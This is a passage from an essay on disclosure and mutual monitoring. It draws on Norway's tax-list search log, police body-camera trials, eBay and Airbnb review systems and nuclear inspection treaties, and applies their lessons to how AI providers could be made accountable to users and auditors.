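The participants did better with the scores because they chose better systems when they used AI, not because they used it more or less often. In each set of ten decisions, they gained about 1.2 correct answers when three systems were bad and about 0.8 when six were. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

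Another 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, but also saw a second score, for the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good one with certainty. They got about three more answers in every ten right than people who saw only names. Yet they handed over only 58% of their decisions to a system that was right 90% of the time, and so earned about a fifth less than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust may explain this.

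Ordinary people used an incomplete signal fairly well, and better than sceptics would have predicted, probably because it was a single number shown when they made their choice and because they soon learned whether each answer was right. A person who asks a chatbot for medical advice may never find out whether the advice was right. The researchers also assigned the scores honestly, whereas a real company can train its model to do well on the test. The experiment tested whether users respond to disclosure, but it had no real sellers, so it couldn't show whether makers of bad systems would improve them.

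### Starting from the reader's question

An accuracy score helps someone choose between two systems, but it doesn't explain why a job applicant was rejected. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) uses this difference to define a system as transparent to a person to the degree that the system's structure can settle the questions that person legitimately asks. Those questions come from the person's role, meaning their rights, duties and practical responsibilities. The same system can therefore be transparent to an auditor and opaque to an applicant.

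Researchers have modelled a decision process as a network that shows where information exists, how it changes as it moves, and which parts people in each role can access. A question may go unanswered because nobody recorded the information, because the person asking can't access it, or because two organisations each hold only part of it. The researchers applied the method to an AI recruitment tool that a Swedish municipality was considering. An applicant who asks why she was rejected needs information from both the supplier and the municipality, because the supplier knows how the tool scores candidates and the municipality knows what its recruiters do with the scores.

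The woman in Ohio might ask who has read her question. If OpenAI keeps a record of every employee who opens a chat, a law could give her access to it. Without such a record, no disclosure rule could produce a true answer, so the law would first have to make the company keep records. If a tracker has passed the chat's address to an advertising company, part of the answer is outside OpenAI.

Brännström and colleagues deliberately leave out of their definition whether the person would understand the answer. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think much of the problem with disclosure is that people don't understand it. Brännström and colleagues reply that the answer to a specific question is usually easier to follow than a general disclosure, which seems right but needs testing. Their definition also depends on someone deciding which questions are legitimate, and a provider would probably accept fewer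 questions than its users would.

### Features of disclosure that works

Disclosure seems to change what an organisation does when the organisation expects to lose something by not changing. A Los Angeles restaurant with a B for hygiene stood to lose about 5% of its revenue, and a platform that defies a regulator risks a fine. A company whose privacy policy goes unread risks very little until somebody proves that it broke the policy. Pressure from customers also depends on whether they have a better alternative. If every chatbot company keeps deleted chats for a month, a user who learns this about one of them can't avoid it by switching to another.

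It also matters who produces the information. County inspectors grade restaurants, but AI providers write most of their own system cards, and platforms write their own entries in the EU database. Using outside inspectors doesn't fully prevent favourable reporting, as the lenient restaurant grading shows. AI auditors who depend on a few large clients would face stronger pressure to be lenient than county employees do.

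The amount of detail should depend on the reader. The sceptics observe that people facing a hard choice usually want advice more than data, and that many would be satisfied with a rating from someone they trust. For a chatbot, that could mean one or two checked facts on the sign-up screen, such as how long the company keeps chats and whether people read them. The logs and test results behind those facts are mainly useful to researchers, who have the time to study them, and to regulators, who also have the power to act on them.

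The hardest part of designing a disclosure rule is choosing a measure that a company can improve only by improving what the measure is meant to track. Los Angeles restaurants raised their hygiene scores, but it is still uncertain whether fewer diners fell ill. An AI provider that had to publish its number of serious incidents could lower the figure by making its models safer, by defining "serious" more narrowly or by looking less hard for incidents. Readers could tell these apart only if someone outside the company set the definition and could check the records behind the count.

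## What happens when people can see who looked at their data

An access log needs to be disclosed only to the person whose record it covers. Norway has offered such a log for its public tax records since 2014. The records had been online for 13 years by then, so we can compare how people behaved with and without the log.

Brin would expect people to look at others' data less if those others could catch them, just as diners in his restaurant example avoid staring. Schneier's argument about power implies that the effect depends on who is looking. A manager who checks a worker's income has little to fear if the worker finds out, but the worker may hesitate to check the manager's. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence that disclosures go unread suggests that hardly anyone would open the log, so little would change.

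A log could also deter useful searches. Someone who suspects a neighbour of cheating on his taxes may not want him to know that she checked. People who favour confidential inspection would probably leave such checks to tax inspectors anyway.

### Norway's tax lists before the log

Norwegian tax lists have been public since at least 1863, according to Finansdepartementet's *Høringsnotat om innstramminger i reglene om offentlige skattelister* (2014), the finance ministry's proposal for the log of who viewed them. For most of that time, people had to look through a book at the local tax office. Supporters thought public lists increased trust in the tax system and discouraged undeclared work and corruption.

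In autumn 2001 a national newspaper put Norway's whole tax list on its website, and its rivals soon followed. Anyone could now look up a colleague's income, wealth and tax from home. The Norwegian media called this "tax pornography" (Czarny, *Tax and income transparency in Norway from 2001 to 2014*, 2024). Some apps ranked people's Facebook friends by income. Others showed the wealth of a street's residents as the user drove along it (The Local, *In Norway, everyone's tax info is just a click away*, 2017).

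Norwegian media also reported that pupils had teased classmates about their parents' incomes. The Local writes that police had caught burglars with their victims' tax data, but Czarny notes that the police denied in 2010 that criminals were using the lists to find victims.

A 2011 change in the law stopped newspapers from putting the lists online. The tax agency's site became the main source, and people had to log in with an electronic ID. The agency also capped searches at 500 per person per month to prevent anyone from copying the whole list. But the system turned each searcher's identity number into a meaningless code before storing it, so neither the agency nor the taxpayer could tell who had looked.

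### How the ministry designed it

The ministry considered closing the lists after three weeks each year. That would have achieved little, since people made over 10 million of the 17 million searches in 2013 in the first three weeks. It also considered taking the lists offline, but thought this would largely abandon a long-standing principle of Norwegian law. It chose instead to let taxpayers see who had searched for them, and predicted that this would put many people off searching out of pure curiosity.

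The ministry acknowledged that the log takes away the searcher's privacy, but decided that the taxpayer's interest should count for more because the law normally keeps a person's finances confidential. In return, it wanted the site to warn people before they searched and the agency to delete the log after a year. It also proposed giving taxpayers the searcher's postcode, so that they would not blame the wrong person when the searcher had a common name.

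Taxpayers get no alert when someone looks them up. To find out, they have to log in and open their search history. It updates every hour and gives the searcher's name, year of birth, postcode and area, according to *Search the tax lists*, a guide from the tax agency Skatteetaten.

### The fall in searches

The agency published the first lists under the new rules in autumn 2014. By nine on the morning of publication, it had counted 80,177 searches, compared with 726,661 at the same point a year earlier, according to newsinenglish.no's *New restrictions limit tax snooping*. The annual totals fell almost as steeply.

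| Period | Searches | People searching | Searches per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 13 million | 709,000 | about 18 |
| 2012 | just under 15 million | 762,794 | about 20 |
| 2013 | just over 17 million | 920,896 | about 18 |
| First year with the log | just over 2 million | 502,103 | about 4 |
| October 2015 to October 2016 | 1.5 million | | |
| 2018 | 1.6 million | | |
| Year to December 2026 | about 1.3 million | | |

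The drop has lasted twelve years, so novelty alone does not explain it. The figures for the log's first year come from newsinenglish.no's *Tax lists released, snooping reduced*, those for 2015–16 and 2018 from The Local, and the latest from Simonsen (2026), *I dag publiseres skattelistene*.

newsinenglish.no links the drop partly to a new duty to register, but people had been logging in since 2011, and searches had kept rising. What changed in 2014 was that the taxpayer could see the searcher's name. The site also mentions a new minimum age of 16, which can't explain much of a fall this large.

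By nine o'clock on the first morning, very few taxpayers could have checked who had looked them up, so searchers were reacting to the chance that somebody would find out. This counts against the prediction based on unread disclosures, because a log can restrain searchers even if most of the people they look up never open it. Presumably the log would stop working if everyone knew that nobody ever opened it.

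The number of people searching fell by 45%, much less than the number of searches. The average searcher went from about 18 searches a year to four. Many Norwegians evidently still looked up a few people but stopped looking up all their neighbors or colleagues, which is roughly what the ministry wanted.

### Who can still look without being seen

Norwegians could still pay someone else to search. Firms charged about 100 to 200 kroner (then $12 to $24) to look someone up, newsinenglish.no reported. At that price, the 18 searches an average user made in 2013 would cost at least 1,800 kroner, so few people would pay out of idle curiosity. But a stalker or a burglar might pay for one search, so the log protects least against the people with the worst motives.

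The agency gives the press a complete electronic copy of the list, and journalists don't appear in the log when they use it. They have to sign an agreement not to put the copy online or pass it on, and the ministry proposed publishing the names of the media organisations that receive it. Businesses can't see who has looked them up.

According to Skatteetaten's *My personal data*, people who request their data from the Norwegian tax agency will not receive logs of who has looked them up in its own systems. A Norwegian can find out that her neighbour checked her income, but she can't use this request to find out which tax official opened her file. In Mann's terms, Norway has exposed coveillance, the watching of equals by equals, but left official surveillance as it was, whereas Schneier would have started with the officials.

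### What open tax lists did to tax and happiness

The best evidence that open lists make people more honest comes from the years when people could search them anonymously. *Taxes on the Internet* (Slemrod, Thoresen and Bø, 2013) uses the fact that, before 2001, football clubs and bands in some municipalities raised money by selling printed copies of the local tax list door to door. People in those places were already used to their neighbours knowing what they earned, so online lists should have affected them less.

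The researchers compared 31 municipalities where clubs had sold the lists with 106 where nobody had, using data on about 370,000 people from 1997 to 2004. They focused on business owners because employers report wages to the tax authorities, which leaves employees little room to cheat. Business owners' average reported income grew by 18.4% where nobody had sold the lists, so that putting them online was a bigger change, and by 16.1% where clubs had sold them. Wage earners' incomes grew by about 20% in both groups of municipalities. After allowing for differences between the people and the places, the researchers estimated that online disclosure raised business owners' reported income by 3.1%.

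*Taxes on the Internet* (Bø, Slemrod and Thoresen, 2015), the published version, reports an increase of about 3%. Czarny adds that the increase was slightly larger in small and sparsely populated places, where it is harder to stay anonymous. The researchers think reduced evasion explains most of the increase, though some owners may have declared more to show off.

There are two reasons for caution. The municipalities with door-to-door sales were not randomly selected, and those without them were larger and had faster-growing populations. In addition, a simpler comparison of all business owners with all wage earners found no effect, possibly because Norway entered a recession in 2001. An earlier study of Japan that Slemrod worked on found no evidence that disclosure raised reported business income in general. Japan published only taxable incomes above 40 million yen, and many taxpayers reported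 just under that threshold.

Online lists also caused social harm, even without anyone committing a crime or breaking a rule. In a 2020 *American Economic Review* article that Czarny also reviews, the economist Ricardo Perez-Truglia used long-running surveys to compare how happy richer and poorer Norwegians were before and after 2001. The gap in happiness widened by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%, with larger changes among people who had better internet access. Poorer people may have discovered that they were worse off than they had thought, or found that acquaintances treated them worse.

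Perez-Truglia measured the effect of opening the lists, but not the effect of naming the people who searched them. If comparing incomes caused the harm, the log may have reduced it by cutting the number of comparisons by nearly 90%, but testing that would require surveys from after 2014.

### Did useful searches stop as well?

An American Economic Association article on Perez-Truglia's work suggests that revealing who searched might deter people from snooping on friends but not from searching for legitimate reasons. If so, most of the searches that remained after 2014 should have had a serious purpose.

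Reck, Slemrod and Vattø (2022) concluded in *Public disclosure of tax information* that people mostly searched public tax records to compare themselves with others, rather than to catch tax cheats. Theirs was the first study of what people look up in a public tax system, and it covered about a million searches from 2014 and 2015. About a quarter of the searches took place within households or workplaces that the researchers could identify. Most people looked up others like themselves, although young people on low incomes also looked up celebrities and older, successful people.

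The log made people search far less, but most of the remaining searches don't seem to help the tax system. The share that do may still have risen from tiny to small. We can't compare the two periods directly, because the earlier system was designed to hide who was searching for whom. For the same reason, we can't tell whether the log deterred workers from looking up their managers more than it deterred managers from looking up workers. Some young people on low incomes still searched under their own names for wealthier people.

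Reck and colleagues also examined whether being searched for made people more honest about their income. They used the timing of searches relative to tax filing, since someone who discovers a search before filing can still declare more income. They found no evidence that people declared more.

This is compatible with the 3% increase after 2001. A plumber who knows that any customer could look her up may report her full income from the start, so she has nothing to correct when someone does. Thor Olav Thoresen, who worked on the earlier study, told The Local that he would be deterred from evading tax because people who see how he lives can easily check what he earns. People can still look up his income, although he can now find out that they did.

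In 2017 the tax agency was receiving 3,000 to 4,000 tips a year, mostly from private individuals, so the log had clearly not ended them. With about 1.5 million searches a year at the time, that is at most one tip for every 375 to 500 searches, even if every tip began with a search. A count of tips from before 2014 would show whether they had fallen. Repeating the comparison of business owners for the years around 2014 would be more useful. If their reported income fell after searchers lost their anonymity, that would suggest the log had weakened a useful check on underreporting as well as discouraging searches made out of curiosity.

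### Logs for officials and hospital staff

Estonia's data tracker, on the government's online portal, shows citizens which public bodies have used their data, when and for what purpose. This is closer to what Schneier wants than the Norwegian log, because it shows citizens the agencies that have power over them rather than neighbours who don't. But an entry generally identifies an institution, which doesn't feel embarrassment as a person would. To learn whether an official had a good reason, the citizen has to ask the agency and rely on it to answer honestly.

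The tracker also covers only the databases that agencies have connected to it, so a citizen who finds no entry can't be sure that nobody looked. Police and intelligence services need some exemption as well, because suspects could otherwise use the tracker to discover that they are under investigation. Delaying the entries would protect most investigations without permanently hiding misuse, such as an officer looking up his former wife.

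In hospitals, the person who looks at a patient's data is usually an identifiable individual, and sometimes a colleague of the patient. In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a nurse with HIV who suspected that colleagues at the hospital where she worked had read her patient file. The hospital's system kept a record of only the five most recent consultations, identified the department but not the person, and deleted the record once the file went back to the archive. She lost in the Finnish courts because she could not prove that anyone had looked. The European Court ruled that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life, and that a right to claim damages afterwards was not enough protection.

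When only the hospital can see who opened a patient's records, it may catch misuse late. The actress Farrah Fawcett suspected that someone at UCLA Medical Center in Los Angeles was selling news of her cancer treatment. As Charles Ornstein reported in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2009, she tested this by keeping the return of her cancer from almost everyone except her doctor, and the story still reached a tabloid within days. The hospital already had the evidence in its computers, but only looked after her test. It found that one employee had opened her records more often than her own doctors had. The employee later pleaded guilty to a federal charge.

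Estonia's health portal lets patients see which health professionals have opened their records. EU law guarantees less. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, *Pankki S*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can find out when an organisation's staff consulted their data and why. If the staff were following instructions, people can get the employees' names only if they need them to exercise their own rights, and even then the employees' rights must be taken into account.

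### A log for chats

People reading chats is the easiest part of a chatbot company's work to log. If someone working for OpenAI opened the Ohio woman's question about the lump in her neck, the company could record the time, the reason and whether the reader worked for a contractor, and show her this within the hour.

But a log of who read users' chats would probably deter fewer readers than the Norwegian log did. Norwegians mostly look up people like themselves, whom they may meet at work or in their neighbourhood. A contractor who reads strangers' chats all day is doing an assigned job and has no reason to be embarrassed. A log might well stop an employee from looking up a former partner, but it would not stop routine review. Users could still learn how often review happens and change their settings or leave. They don't need reviewers' names for that, and angry users might harass reviewers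 they could identify. The rule in the *Pankki S* case, which gives people the date and purpose but usually not the name, would suit chats better than the Norwegian one.

Existing privacy measures can prevent a provider from telling users who viewed their data. Once Google has detached a Gemini chat from the user's account for review, it can't tell her that someone read it. The Norwegian ministry faced a similar problem and proposed storing searchers under encrypted codes, with their names in a separate table that the system would consult only when a taxpayer asked. A provider could use codes to hide users from reviewers, with a separate system matching each code to an account, but the chats would no longer be fully anonymous.

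Software is harder to fit into a log because it handles every message. Suppose a user sends 20 messages a day and three classifiers score each one. A complete log would gain 60 lines a day, or nearly 22,000 a year, and a single line about a human reader would be easy to miss. Describing the routine checks once for all users would be better, with each user's log showing only what the checks led to: a human review, a suspended account, an alert to a parent or a report to the police. Police reports might be logged after a delay.

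Some automated analysis affects a user without producing any such event. ChatGPT could save a memory that the woman may be ill and use it in her later conversations without any employee opening her chat. A log of human readers would then be empty, and a log of consequences would include the memory only if OpenAI chose to count it as a consequence.

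## Mutual monitoring between police and public, buyers and sellers, and rival states

A person can use an access log to see who has viewed her records, but not to monitor those viewers in return. In three other settings, each side has been able to watch the other. Police and citizens film each other in the street, buyers and sellers rate each other online, and the United States and Russia spent years inspecting each other's nuclear missiles.

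### Cameras on police officers

A body-worn camera is a small video recorder on an officer's uniform or glasses. Supporters hoped that both the officer and the citizen would behave better if they knew they were on film. But the camera points at the citizen and the police department keeps the recording, so the arrangement is less equal than it first appears. *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) discusses surveys which suggest that officers like the cameras mainly because the recordings protect them from unfair complaints.

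The first randomised trial of police body-worn cameras took place in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people. Over a year starting in February 2012, Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland randomly divided 988 patrol shifts into 489 with cameras and 499 without, as they report in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*. All 54 front-line officers took part. On camera shifts, they had to record almost every encounter and tell people they were being recorded.

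Officers used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without them. They had used it 67 times in the year before the trial. Complaints from the public fell from 24 to 3.

Rialto became famous for its fall in complaints, but the randomised comparison doesn't show that cameras caused it, because two of the three complaints came from camera shifts. Complaints fell only relative to earlier years, and anything else that changed in the department could have contributed. Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers learned restraint on camera shifts and kept it up on other shifts. That may be true, but the trial had no comparison group of officers who never wore cameras.

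The result on force is also uncertain because it rests on 25 incidents. In the main statistical model, force was about twice as likely without cameras, but the plausible range ran from slightly less likely to almost five times as likely. The difference was statistically significant in a second calculation, which used force per 1,000 encounters. Rialto's police chief managed the trial and was one of the researchers, who acknowledge that cameras may work differently where the person in charge has less influence.

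*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, reports a much larger trial in Washington DC, in which 1,189 officers received cameras and 1,035 did not. The researchers randomised officers instead of shifts, so no officer was supposed to alternate between working with and without a camera. They followed the officers for at least seven months.

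| Study | Comparison | Use of force with cameras | Complaints with cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rialto | 489 camera shifts and 499 others | 8 incidents, against 17 | 2 complaints, against 1 |
| Washington DC | 1,922 officers in the seven police districts | 74 more per 1,000 officers a year, not significant | 57 more per 1,000 officers a year, not significant |
| Lum and colleagues | 30 studies, mostly American | 6.8% lower, not significant | 16.6% lower |

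The Washington trial's results are compatible with anything from about 100 fewer use-of-force incidents per 1,000 officers a year to about 245 more. The trial therefore doesn't show that cameras increased the use of force, but it also doesn't support the hope that they would halve it.

Yokum and colleagues considered two reasons they might have missed a real effect of the cameras. Officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together, so the cameras might also have restrained the officers who weren't wearing them. But use of force and complaints did not fall in either group after the cameras were introduced. Officers might also have already assumed that someone was filming them on a phone, so the researchers looked at force used at night, when fewer other cameras are around, and again found no effect.

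Perhaps people stop noticing the camera. Lum and colleagues cite three studies in which most citizens couldn't remember whether the officer had worn one. Brin's restaurant example depends on diners noticing who is looking at them, so people can't be embarrassed in the same way by a camera they don't notice.

The review by Lum and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, a research network that publishes evidence reviews on social policy, did find fewer complaints, but the reason is unclear. Officers may have behaved better, or people may have been less willing to complain when the recording might show them behaving badly.

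### Who switches the camera on, and who releases the film

Some of the disagreement between trials may come from who decided when the cameras recorded. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) re-examined ten trials involving 2,122 officers. On average, cameras had made no difference to police use of force. The paper then grouped the trials by whether officers had obeyed the instruction to record every encounter from the start.

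In three of the ten trials, officers followed the rules on when to record, and they used force 37% less on camera shifts than on other shifts. In another three, officers chose for themselves when to record on camera shifts, and they used force 71% more on those shifts than on the others. In the remaining four, officers ignored the rules on both kinds of shift, so the shifts hardly differed, and the amount of force was about the same on both.

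Compliance was not randomly assigned, however, so departments that made their officers follow the recording rule may also have supervised them better in general. Lum and colleagues found a similar pattern, with force 15.8% lower where officers had little or no choice about recording and 22.1% higher where they had a lot. Neither figure was statistically significant alone, though the trend was. Their data included the same ten trials, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

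Police officers in Washington, D.C., had to start recording as soon as they received a call, and they mostly did. Those with body cameras uploaded about 665 videos each a year, yet the cameras made no measurable difference. Taking away officers' discretion over when to record may help in some places, but it doesn't guarantee an effect, so discretion alone doesn't explain whether cameras work.

Who controls the recording matters after the encounter. In 2017, body cameras recorded the Minneapolis officer Derek Chauvin pressing his knee into the neck of a handcuffed woman and, later, kneeling on a 14-year-old boy. His supervisors had the recordings and cleared him. In 2020, Chauvin killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck. According to ProPublica, the city released the 2017 recordings only in 2023, after a judge ordered it to.

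ProPublica also examined American police killings from June 2022 and found 79 with body-camera footage. A year and a half later, police had released footage in 33 of them. New York's police had promised in 2020 to publish footage of critical incidents within 30 days, but did so for two of the next 380 incidents. Under the department's 2017 policy, an officer facing a complaint could watch the footage before making a statement, while a member of the public had to request it from the police. In Chicago, an independent office decides what to release from police shootings and other serious incidents, an arrangement that ProPublica describes as apparently unique in the country.

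None of the trials varied who controlled the footage. They tested whether people behave differently when a camera is present, and Lum and colleagues found no research on whether cameras make the police more accountable. We therefore can't infer from the disappointing results what would happen if an outside body held the recordings.

### Revenge on eBay

Buyers and sellers who rate each other online start from a more equal position, since each writes a record that everyone can read. Until 2007, an eBay buyer and seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative after a sale, and each rating appeared immediately. But the buyer took more risk, because buyers normally pay before the seller ships. A dishonest seller can keep the money, while a seller whose buyer doesn't pay still has the goods.

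Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed about 700,000 eBay sales from 2006 and 2007. Buyers and sellers each left feedback about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have left feedback in 49% of sales, but both did in 64%. People evidently left feedback in response to feedback, which is useful when a satisfied buyer prompts a satisfied seller to report that the sale went well.

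The same habit discouraged complaints. When both parties left a poor rating, the seller's came second in over 85% of cases. Sellers who returned a negative rating typically did so within a day, while those who gave a negative rating to a satisfied buyer took about three days. The two ratings also matched much more closely when the seller went second. If the ratings had only reflected how the sale went, the order shouldn't have mattered so much.

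Sellers could gain from retaliating against buyers who gave them poor ratings. Other buyers could see the retaliation in a seller's history and hesitate to complain. The two parties could also agree to withdraw their ratings, so a seller who had retaliated could offer to withdraw that rating if the buyer did the same. In more than 70% of sales where only the buyer left a poor rating, the buyer had waited for the seller to rate first. Other unhappy buyers probably said nothing, which made a seller's good record less informative.

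Bolton and colleagues compared two fixes. The first would hide both ratings so that neither party could base its rating on the other's. But without the exchange of compliments, people could report fewer good sales, leaving complaints over-represented. The second would keep the existing ratings and add seller scores that only buyers could give.

The team first had volunteers trade under different feedback rules in a small laboratory version of eBay, to limit the risk of experimenting on a market with 84 million users. *Engineering Trust* reports that changing how feedback flowed produced more accurate reputations, more trust and more efficient trade. Researchers could see this more directly in the laboratory than in eBay's records because they set the costs and values of the goods themselves.

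eBay adopted the second repair in spring 2007. It showed the new scores only as averages, which made it hard for a seller to identify an unhappy buyer. In May 2008 it went further and stopped sellers from leaving negative or neutral ratings at all. Sellers lost a way to warn each other about buyers who didn't pay, and Bolton and colleagues had heard stories of buyers who used the threat of a bad rating as blackmail. But a seller could still report a non-paying buyer to eBay.

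The economists Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl studied eBay's 2008 change to its ratings in a 2016 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*. They found that buyers became more satisfied and that sellers did not leave the site in greater numbers, and concluded that existing sellers had started to behave better. eBay had improved the market by making its ratings less equal, which fits Schneier's view that disclosure should fall more heavily on the party with more power to do harm.

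### How Airbnb removed the threat

A one-sided system would suit Airbnb less well, because a guest can damage a host's home. Holtz and Fradkin, two economists who studied the company, add in *Tit for Tat?* that platforms also use ratings of both sides to find and remove bad participants. Airbnb therefore kept mutual reviews and changed their timing. Before 2014, a review appeared as soon as someone submitted it. Under the new rule, Airbnb holds each review until both are in or two weeks have passed since the guest checked out, according to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*.

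Suppose Ana stays in Ben's flat, where the shower leaks and he ignores her messages. She leaves on 1 June.

| Date | Reviews appear at once | Reviews stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Ana gives two stars, and Ben reads her review | Ana gives two stars, but Ben can't read her review |
| 4 June | Ben writes that Ana left the flat filthy | Ben has to review Ana without knowing what she wrote |
| 15 June | Ana's next host reads Ben's review and turns her down | Airbnb publishes whatever it has, and Ben can no longer add a review |

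The new rule stops Ben from making his review depend on Ana's, though it doesn't make him any kinder. Suppose a bad review would cause Ana trouble with later bookings equivalent to losing $50. If Ben would write one 60% of the time after reading a complaint, but only 5% of the time otherwise, then under the old rule an honest complaint raises her expected loss by 55% of $50, or $27.50, so she might well keep quiet about the shower. Under the new rule, his chance of writing a bad review is the same whatever she submits, so honesty doesn't add to her expected loss.

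The deadline is essential because without it, Ben could wait until Airbnb published Ana's review and then take revenge. Even with the deadline, the protection is incomplete, because her messages about the shower may let him guess what she wrote. If that raised his chance of writing a bad review from 5% to 15%, an honest review would cost her $5 on average.

Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, ran a large experiment on Airbnb that hid guests' and hosts' reviews of each other until both had submitted one or the review period had ended. People whose reviews were hidden wrote more of them, partly to find out what the other person had written. They also retaliated less and returned fewer favours, and ratings fell as a result.

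Fradkin writes in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that he and his colleagues found no effect of more honest reviews on market outcomes, even with large samples, although such reviews should help people choose better places to stay. They also tested incentives for guests to write reviews. The extra reviews were more negative than usual but less closely related to quality, and the match between guests and homes got worse. Lower ratings alone are therefore poor evidence that a review system has become more accurate.

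The laboratory result for eBay and the field result for Airbnb don't necessarily conflict. Airbnb's guests also had photographs, descriptions and earlier reviews, so a small improvement in new reviews may have added little to what they already knew.

### Counting warheads under New START

Rival states have much stronger reasons to hide things than hosts and guests do. The New START treaty, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Each country could use satellites to count the other's missile silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile, so both had to let the other's inspectors onto their bases.

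Twice a year, each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations. Each missile and bomber had its own identification number, and the two sides notified each other of movements and other changes. Inspectors checked a sample. Each country could make up to 18 visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones.

An inspection team gave at least 32 hours' notice of its arrival but named the base only after landing. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it so they could count its warheads.

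Each side could cover its warheads before the other inspected them, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The inspectors could use radiation detectors only to confirm that an object the hosts had described as non-nuclear really was.

If one in ten missiles carried extra warheads, inspectors who checked ten missiles at random each year would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. A government that cheated would also not know in advance which base the inspectors would visit.

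The inspections lasted about nine years, until both sides stopped them in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. Both governments said they would respect the limits on weapons, but neither could inspect the other's missiles on site any more. The treaty permitted only one extension, which the two countries had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

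### Photographs under Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and take photographs. Signed in 1992, it took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe. They made more than 1,500 flights under the treaty.

Quotas determined how many flights each country had to accept, and no country could make more flights than it accepted. The United States had to accept up to 42 a year, as did Russia and Belarus together, while Portugal had to accept two. The visitors gave 72 hours' notice before arriving. Officials from the host country flew with them and could inspect the cameras beforehand or insist that the visitors use one of the host's planes.

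The treaty limited the photographs to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry but too coarse for fine technical detail. Both countries received the pictures, and any other member could buy a copy. This prevented either side from releasing only the images that suited it, which a police department can do with its film.

Members had equal rights to fly but did not benefit equally. The United States already had excellent spy satellites, so it learned relatively little from the flights, while many smaller members had no such satellites. The weaker countries probably gained more from each new photograph, the opposite of what Schneier's exponent would suggest. The United States, one of the most powerful members, therefore also had the least to lose by leaving.

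The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020 after accusing Russia of breaking it by restricting observation flights. Russia had limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, and kept flights away from part of its border with Georgia. After the US withdrawal, Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to pass their pictures to Washington. It didn't get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021. The treaty still binds the other members, but it no longer includes the two countries whose rivalry had made it most valuable.

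### Holding the record

Much like a police department with its footage, an AI provider makes the records, stores them and decides who sees most of them. If the Washington trial is a guide, more recording wouldn't necessarily change the provider's behaviour. Chicago's arrangement looks more promising, and an AI version would let an outside body decide what to publish about a serious incident. Another possibility, modelled on Open Skies, is that both sides automatically receive a copy of the records.

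A chatbot user can save the whole conversation, though not a record of who read it. This is one advantage over a person under arrest, who doesn't get a copy of the officer's video when the encounter ends.

Bystanders can film the police, but they cannot film an AI provider deciding how to use its customers' chats. In 2015 a passer-by filmed a South Carolina officer shooting Walter Scott in the back, and the film contradicted the police account. A camera could capture the shooting because it happened at a particular time and place, whereas a provider's decision may take several teams months.

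### Retaliation and its limits

A provider can punish a critic by closing their account or refusing them access to its next model, while an ordinary user has no comparable way to punish a provider. eBay's experience suggests that giving both parties the same powers may not protect the weaker one, and that it can be better to take away the stronger party's means of retaliation. For AI, that could mean forbidding providers to suspend researchers for publishing unwelcome results.

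Airbnb's solution, which hides each review until both are submitted or the deadline passes, would protect AI evaluators less. A guest is unlikely to need the same host's flat again, so the host can do little to retaliate after the deadline. An outside evaluator usually wants to test the provider's next model too, so the provider can read the evaluator's report when it appears and retaliate months later. Averaging ratings wouldn't hide the critic either, because a provider has only a few outside evaluators, while a seller may have thousands of buyers.

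eBay and Airbnb could also change the rules because they ran the market and could expel anyone who disobeyed. No company stands above the largest AI providers in this way, so a government would have to do it. Even then, ratings by users would reveal only part of a provider's conduct. A buyer knows whether the parcel arrived, but a user generally can't tell whether the company deleted her chat.

### The freedom to leave

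Both arms treaties worked while each side thought that what it learned was worth what it revealed. Either side could leave, and eventually a political quarrel mattered more than the information. An AI provider that lets an overseer inspect it under a voluntary agreement can likewise end the inspections just when they become most important. A legal duty to allow inspections is harder to escape, because the provider would have to give up its customers in that country.

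Users can leave more easily than states can, but leaving has less effect. When the United States stopped sending data in 2023, Russia lost something it could not easily replace. When one person closes her ChatGPT account, OpenAI loses almost nothing. If she stays and the company refuses a request, she can't retaliate by refusing inspections, because she has no secret sites that the company wants to inspect.

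Missiles are also much easier to count than AI models. They are large, take a long time to build and can carry identification numbers, while a company can copy a model's weights onto other computers without building anything. There is also no agreed number, like 1,550 warheads, for judging whether a provider is within safe limits. The covers on the warheads are a more useful precedent than the counting, because they let an inspector confirm one declared fact without learning related secrets.

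## What auditors need in order to find faults

The access an AI auditor needs depends on the kind of fault. Some faults appear in a model's answers, and others appear only in the calculations behind those answers. Many lie outside the model, in how the provider trained or monitors it.

### Three kinds of access

Suppose an employer scores job applications with a model that marks women down. An auditor with black-box access can discover this by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the scores.

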